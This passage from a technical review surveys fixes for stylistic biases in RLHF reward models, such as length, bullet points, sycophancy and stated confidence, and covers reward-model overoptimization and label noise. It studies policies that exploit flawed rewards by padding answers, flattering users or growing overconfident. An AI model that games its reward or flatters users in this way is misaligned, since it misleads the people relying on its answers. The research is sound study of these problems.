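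Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy. The increase for lists isn't surprising, because people liked the lists in this study and the new pairs trained the reward models to prefer responses without them.

Adding such pairs can easily overcorrect the bias. Suppose a bulleted answer wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons with a plain one, and the reward model can't tell the answers apart in any other way. Adding 100 pairs in which the bulleted answer loses brings its win rate to 50% and the reward gap δ to zero. Adding 1,000 such pairs instead brings the win rate to 27.5% and δ to about −0.97, which is a strong penalty on bullets.

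Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, and each answer is equally likely to get the label "preferred". In the same example, adding 1,000 ties lowers δ from 0.2 to 0.1, and adding 3,000 lowers it to 0.05. Adding more brings δ closer to zero but never below it.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out which ties are most useful for DPO. For a simplified policy, they show that the gradient of a tie's loss is

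$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where *d* is the difference between the two answers' surface features and *m* is the difference between their implicit rewards. If the policy is already indifferent between the answers, *m* is zero and the tie has no effect. The researchers therefore choose the ties with the largest *m* in either direction, which they can find by scoring each answer without further training.

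They tested this by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks with a planted bias. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age went with better hotels in training but with worse ones in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the second, safe answers had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, and the model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Both tests measure choices between given options, so they don't show how the policy's own writing changed.

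To make a tie between two answers, developers must change the style of one without changing its quality. Deleting emojis usually does this, but shortening an answer often doesn't, because the extra words may contain information.

### Changing the reward model's scores

*ODIN* (2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one trained to track answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers discard the length output before optimizing a policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this reduced the remaining output's correlation with length to nearly zero and largely preserved accuracy. Policies trained on it also did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. When Bu and colleagues implemented ODIN themselves, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), so this doesn't contradict the original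 result, which compared policies at equal length.

Other methods estimate how reward depends on length and then remove that relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a straight line fits this relationship poorly. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. It then trains the reward model on the preference labels again, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the small network can fit any length bias that remains. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers and flattened for longer ones, sometimes dipping slightly.

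FiMi-RM became less accurate when the preferred answer was longer and more accurate when it was shorter. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a loss of judgment, because the preferred answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model could score 58% by always choosing the longer answer. But some of those longer answers may have been preferred because they were more complete, and penalizing all correlation with length also removes credit for completeness.

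*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, corrects reward scores for length without retraining the reward model. It fits a smooth curve to the scores and lengths of many answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. DPO policies trained on the corrected scores had length-adjusted win rates 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original scores.

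The results were less favorable when Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration with best-of-64 sampling on five reward models. With answers to all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-*n* compares, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After calibration, most of the reward models favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, while all five favored longer ones on GSM8K's math problems. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

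Differences between prompts could explain this. If answers to some questions tend to be both long and high-scoring, the fitted curve slopes upward even if length doesn't affect scores within any one question. Subtracting the curve then penalizes longer answers to each question. Hard math problems could have the opposite effect because their answers tend to be long and score low. The changes in win rate were small, and the researchers did not tune the method for each reward model.

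### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Just before the final output, a reward model describes each answer with a long list of numbers, the vector **h**. To find the direction in which length changes this vector, the researchers took correct solutions to math problems and had a language model make each one wordier. They averaged the vectors of the wordy and concise versions separately, then took the difference:

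$$\mathbf{p}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{long}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{short}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{long}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{short}}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-s\,(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

The second formula subtracts the part of **h** that lies along **p**. The strength *s* is normally 1, which removes that part completely. If the score is a weighted sum with weights **w**, the edit lowers it by $s(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h)(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p)$.

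Suppose **h** has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A short correct answer (1, 0.5) scores 0.9, and a long wrong one (0, 5) scores 1.0. If **p** is (0, 1), the edit removes length and the scores become 0.8 and 0, so the correct answer now scores higher.

The result depends on finding the right direction. If the long examples had also been correct more often, **p** might have been (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction would cut a correct answer's advantage over an equally long wrong one from 0.8 to about 0.42. Fein and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing two correct solutions to the same problem.

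Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty left it unchanged. In best-of-64 sampling, the length edit reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but in Lamparth and colleagues' breakdown, the whole gain came from the oldest and weakest reward model. Accuracy with the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

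The best strength at which to remove a bias direction varies between reward models. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence at full strength, the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence level and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The method also failed on sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems, perhaps because the reward model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

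### Changing the training objective

A developer can also penalize the policy for the feature without changing the reward model. R-DPO, Park and colleagues' modified version of DPO, in theory amounts to subtracting a fixed reward per token, as Lamparth and colleagues note. It shortened answers, but in one setting on the Reddit summaries the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

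Shapira and colleagues derive how large such a penalty needs to be. Among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Subtracting a particular penalty from the reward of agreeing answers produces this policy.

The same reasoning works for bullet points. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for the base policy's bulleted and plain answers to a prompt. A penalty λ on bulleted answers multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Their share stays at the base policy's level if the two averages are then equal, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

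$$\lambda=\beta\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. If style and quality are independent, the penalty λ equals δ. In the earlier example with δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 brings the share of bulleted answers back down from 65% to 20%, and 95% of answers are still correct. Doubling β instead would only partly undo the increase and would lower accuracy.

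But holding a feature at its original level isn't the same as removing bias. Suppose that 60% of the base policy's bulleted answers are correct, compared with 40% of its plain ones, and that correctness adds 0.3 to the reward. The formula now gives a penalty of about 0.24. Of this, 0.2 cancels the raters' preference for bullets, and the rest cancels the advantage bulleted answers have from being correct more often. With a penalty of 0.2, the share of bulleted answers would rise to 26%, entirely because of quality. Shapira and colleagues derive their penalty but don't train a policy with it.

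### How far the tests went

| Fix | Most direct test |
|---|---|
| Deleting formatted pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | DPO policy; formatting still increased |
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models only |
| Selected ties (Moya and colleagues) | Small DPO policies, choosing between given options |
| Separate length output (ODIN) | Policies trained with PPO |
| Post-hoc calibration (Huang and colleagues) | DPO policies and best-of-64 |
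| Fitted length curve (Zhao and colleagues) | DPO policies and best-of-8 |
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | Best-of-64; no policy trained |
| Length charge in DPO (Park and colleagues) | DPO policies |
| Smallest sufficient penalty (Shapira and colleagues) | None |

Of these methods, FiMi-RM has some of the most consistent results on trained policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it improved length-adjusted win rates and shortened answers in all seven settings its developers reported. The developers didn't report margins of error or measure whether other stylistic features changed.

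### When the correction goes too far

Several leading reward models now have the opposite bias, against long answers, in at least one setting. For each math problem, Fein and colleagues gave five reward models a wrong solution and two correct ones, one concise and one wordy. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the wordy correct ones 477. Since both of the latter were correct, a reward model should prefer them to the wrong solution equally often. The oldest reward model preferred the correct solution much more often when it was wordy, but several of the newer ones did so less often, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above a long correct one.

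The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The test is extreme, because the wordy solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones. On ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, only one of the four newer reward models tended to score longer answers lower. So the penalty may apply mainly to heavy padding, though even a heavily padded correct solution should score higher than a wrong one.

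Overcorrection can also hurt when people want a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues found that, on prompts where raters favored the longer answer, balancing the training data by length and using ODIN's separate outputs each more than doubled reward models' failure rate. Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps the length output and adjusts its weight to suit the prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting policy beat an ordinary one by 37% to 28%, and its answers were somewhat shorter.

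### When one bias replaces another

Suppressing one feature can change others that tend to occur with it. If a policy's longer answers also contain more hedges, a penalty on length will favor answers with fewer hedges, even though it measures only length. If both features are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, a penalty that shortens answers by one standard deviation also reduces hedging by ρ standard deviations. Lamparth and colleagues call a harmful or useless shift of this kind *reward bias substitution*.

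They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model that had led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each run with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they asked the policy to answer trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
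|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident while getting many more trivia questions wrong. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, and a developer who checked only this accuracy and length would have judged the fix a success.

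However, confidence rose only slightly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them from the fall in accuracy. That fall varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for the final accuracy. The larger penalty also made answers shorter than before any training. The smaller penalty returned them to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too weak to be conclusive.

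A heavy length penalty clearly did damage, but it is less clear that the policy learned to sound confident because confidence earned reward. The researchers think the penalty removed hedges, which already lower reward model scores, but they didn't measure whether the reward model scored the trained policy's answers higher when they sounded confident. They also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

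The side effects of a length penalty are hard to predict. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly, although a penalty that favors shorter answers might be expected to increase it. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict, those that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

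### Checking the optimized policy

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof changes only the base policy and keeps the reward model, the fix and the test answers the same. Longer answers may contain more hedging under one base policy and more repetition under another, so the same length penalty has different side effects. The test answers don't show which of these patterns a policy will produce.

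They recommend several checks:

- **Optimize something.** Use the corrected reward model for best-of-*n* sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, then measure true quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
- **Measure features the fix didn't target.** These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- **Compare answers to the same prompt.** A correlation across all prompts can disappear while the one that affects selection grows.
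- **Report the spread of scores before and after.** A fix that shrinks the spread also weakens optimization.
- **Try at least two base policies from different model families.**
- **If quality falls, apply the fix at partial strength.** If a weaker version improves quality, the original went too far. If no strength helps, the fix is probably removing something that raters were right to value.

None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five of them, including the projection method that some of the same researchers had developed, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved quality in an optimized policy, but their developers hadn't measured enough other features. For the remaining thirteen, no test isolated the method's effect on a policy's quality. Even a method that passed every check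 could still have side effects that nobody had measured.

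## Whether label quality or optimization strength matters more

Most of these fixes target a feature that someone has named in advance. Developers can avoid that requirement by optimizing the policy less, which limits every feature at once, or by collecting less biased labels, which leaves less bias to amplify. Good evidence supports both approaches. Overoptimization appears even when the labels contain no mistakes, but optimization won't spread a style that earns no extra reward.

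### Overoptimization with error-free labels

The best case for blaming optimization comes from an experiment without human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, so every label was correct by that measure. They then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels and optimized policies against them.

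As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. Perfect labels didn't prevent this, because a reward model trained on a finite number of them still overrates some answers, and optimization makes those answers more common.

The researchers found formulas that fit the gold score well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score is

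$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* describes how fast the gold score improves early on, and *b* describes how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-*n*, with a gain of $a^2/(4b)$, and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, with a gain of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

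If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and falls back to its starting value by 16 nats. The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the data and didn't derive them from theory. But the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose using results from up to 1,000 samples, also predicted the gold score at up to 60,000.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while *b* shrank. With *a* at 1, cutting *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raise the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels made a large difference, but training on the same labels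 four times was no better than training on them once.

Gao and colleagues ran their main reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher score from the reward model at any given distance from the base policy, but not a higher gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the important decision is how far to let the policy move, and a KL penalty is just one way to enforce that limit.

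The experiment by Gao and colleagues couldn't have detected a stylistic bias shared by the raters, because the gold reward model had learned from human labels and would have the same bias. If the gold score included 0.2 points for bullets, a policy that went from 20% to 93% bulleted answers would gain about 0.15 points without improving its content, and the gain would look like progress. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

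### Why the gold score falls

Ordinary random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, this is 0.8. The gold score grows more slowly than the reward, but it never turns down.

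Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. They give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after it stops helping. On this account, both the labels and the optimization are responsible, because the labels teach the reward model to favor length and optimization takes the policy to lengths that no rater judged.

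Extreme errors are another possible cause. Suppose one answer in a million is scored 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward and moves only 0.08 nats from the base policy. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at that distance could gain at most about 0.4 points from them.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base policy. When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, they find that weakening the KL penalty lets true quality keep rising. The errors they measured in open reward models were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed case is mainly a concern for future reward signals.

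Bullet points can spread even with light tails, and heavy tails don't explain their spread, because a list earns a small fixed bonus. In the earlier example with δ = 0.2, lowering β to 0.05 raised the share of correct answers to 99.8% and the share of bulleted answers to 93%. Quality and an unwanted style can increase together, so a policy can badly exaggerate a style while still far from overoptimization.

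### How many labels support how much optimization

Labels and optimization also limit each other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much a policy can gain from *M* comparisons if it may move at most *K* nats. In their model, every possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average true reward can then rise by at most

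$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The limit from *K* is the same one that applied to bell curves earlier. The limit from the data depends on the number of labeled answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the labels can't exceed this bound with *N* ≈ 2*pM*.

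If *p* is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support about 10 nats of optimization and a million support about 14.5. Optimizing further than the labels support adds no benefit in this model, and with a real reward model it risks overoptimization. This hundredfold increase in labels raises the greatest possible gain by only 21%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels, then used best-of-*n* sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added enough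 noise to reverse 33.6% of the labels, though the results fit it somewhat less closely.

These results are not enough to determine how to deal with a stylistic bias. The theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, so it can't represent a bonus that all bulleted answers share. The experiments measure success with a gold reward model, so any stylistic preference in that model would count as quality.

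### What more labels can't fix

Shapira and colleagues argue most directly for the importance of labels when they write that optimization "can amplify but does not create these biases". Their best-of-*n* test fits this claim, since a larger *n* made sycophancy rarer on prompts where the reward model favored corrections. Limiting optimization on all prompts would have reduced that improvement as well as the unwanted increases in sycophancy on other prompts.

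Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that raters share, and optimization can make even a small one conspicuous. In an illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, strained working conditions affect a fifth of the labels and make raters 15 percentage points more likely to favor some style. The style's overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%, which gives a δ of 0.12. At β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the style by 3.3.

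Shared working conditions also make such a bias hard to measure. The paper considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Collecting new labels during training has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers cover the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\ln k$. They assume that *a* and *b* stay constant from round to round, and they didn't test the prediction. Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors on the policy's latest answers, but if the same raters supply them, they will contain the same preference for bullets.

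Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preference data, but they consider eliminating human bias from the labels often infeasible, so they propose a penalty on the reward instead.

### Changing the labels or the optimization

Singhal and colleagues come closest to comparing the two remedies directly, because they tested both on the same datasets with the same starting models and simulated judges. The table gives average answer length in tokens, with the win rate against standard PPO in parentheses.

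| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Three times the KL weight | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Labels balanced by length | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Tripling the KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12 removed most of the extra length on WebGPT, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. The judges may have favored the longer answers for their length, but that can't explain the result on RLCD, where answers stayed about as long and the policy still won only 43%. On Stack, length barely changed, although the 256-token limit may have hidden some of the effect. The researchers couldn't test much larger KL weights because training stopped converging.

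Balancing the Stack labels by length cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons. A judge biased toward length would have worked against them, so this is good evidence of a real improvement. The correction wasn't neutral, however, because it left answers much shorter than they were before PPO. The balanced reward model was also less accurate on the remaining preference test (61.9% versus 70%), so lower accuracy didn't mean a worse policy.

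Balancing didn't work as well on WebGPT and RLCD. The paper reports no policy for WebGPT, where the balanced reward model had learned almost nothing, and the RLCD policy won only 44% of comparisons.

Adding mismatched pairs was gentler. The researchers took an answer that had lost its original comparison and labeled it better than an answer to a different question. To get these pairs right, a reward model has to check whether the answer fits the prompt. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. The policy's answers were 40% shorter than standard PPO's, and the judges rated them about as good. On Stack, the policy won 58% of comparisons with no change in length, while on RLCD its answers became longer and lost more often.

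Weakening optimization could do about as well as changing the labels on WebGPT. Rescaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation, and the division affects optimization strength in the same way as changing β. Rescaling shortened answers to 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, a practical tie. Changing the labels was clearly better on Stack, and neither approach did well on RLCD.

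Penalizing length directly was less reliable than any of these. The penalty kept the reward from improving during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it shortened answers to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the main source of the length bias. Their comparison supports this, but they tested only one or two strengths of each remedy. A moderate increase in the KL weight might have preserved more quality on WebGPT, and partial balancing might have left a usable reward model.

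### Noisy labels and biased labels

"Better labels" can mean fewer random mistakes or less shared bias, and the two have different effects on style. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) studies random mistakes and cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training have the wrong winner.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and added errors to its labels in three ways. One method flipped labels at random. The other two made errors more likely when the answers were close in quality, one by drawing the winner from a Bradley-Terry model and the other by adding Gaussian noise to each score. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on two tasks, Reddit post summarization and dialogue, and measured how often the gold reward model scored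 its answers higher than those of the SFT model.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong and became harmful only when the labels were random. The three kinds of error had similar effects.

A stronger KL penalty generally didn't make up for the label errors, and it made results worse in some of the summarization runs. Filtering worked better. Keeping only pairs with an estimated confidence above 80% discarded more than half the data but improved the policy under both kinds of error that depend on quality. Filtering didn't help with completely random reversals, because those are as common among clear cases as among close ones.

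Developers may not get the same benefit from filtering, because the paper's formula for confidence uses the gold reward, which nobody has in practice. A developer would have to rely on a learned reward model, and Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' most confident predictions correlated with length. Keeping the confident pairs could therefore strengthen the length bias in the remaining data.

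None of the three kinds of error favors a particular style, but even random errors can change the balance between style and quality. Suppose raters recognize a better answer 80% of the time and pick the bulleted one of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If a random 20% of the labels are flipped, the 80% falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the 55% falls to 53%.

| Preference | Win rate | With 20% flips | Log-odds | With 20% flips | Share of log-odds left |
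|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better answer | 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| Better answer | 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Bullets | 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |

Label noise shrinks the quality signal proportionally more than the bias. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference appears no stronger than 80%, so the clearest judgments weaken the most. A developer could restore the influence of the 80% preference by lowering β to 54% of its old value, but bullets would then have about 10% more influence than with clean labels. Lowering β enough to restore the 95% preference would give bullets 46% more influence than with clean labels.

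At a fixed β, though, the flips make bullets less common. If the base policy uses them in 20% of answers and β is 0.1, the ideal policy uses them in 65% with clean labels and 45% with noisy ones. Correcting random errors would therefore improve quality but also make the unwanted style more common. Only labels with less shared bias would reduce the style without weakening the quality signal.

Standard benchmarks may not show whether a dataset's label errors are random or systematic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies ratings on a graded scale, replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Shifting the ratings systematically left it between 80.8% and 84.6%. This evidence is indirect, because the shift changed how raters used the scale and didn't favor a style. Still, it shows that a reward model can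 learn from systematically distorted labels and score normally on a benchmark.

### What each explanation leaves out

Optimization strength doesn't predict which features will change. With the same KL weight, Singhal and colleagues got longer answers from the original Stack labels and shorter ones from the balanced labels.

Labels alone don't predict how much a model's style will change either. Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest preference for length but the largest increase in length after PPO, and GRPO can lengthen answers even when the reward checks only correctness. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence and accuracy changed even though the labels stayed the same.

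Some of what label quality and optimization strength leave unexplained comes from how the reward model turns labels into scores. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data. The one that scored several aspects of an answer separately led to shorter answers and a higher length-adjusted win rate, though their method also adjusted the training as it went. Scoring answers this way requires neither new labels nor a general limit on optimization.

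The two explanations are easiest to compare when an experiment varies both causes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that going from one sample to best-of-16 raised the frequency of an unwanted feature from 11.0% to 33.2% when the feature was weakly tied to quality, but didn't raise it when the tie was negligible. Neither cause was enough by itself, as expected if the change in style depends on δ/β.

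A fuller test would train reward models on labels with several known levels of bias, then optimize a policy against each at several values of β. In the ideal case, halving δ and doubling β should have the same effect on style, so the comparison would depend on how much each one reduces quality. The judges would have to be indifferent to the style, or the experiment would miss what the gold reward models miss.
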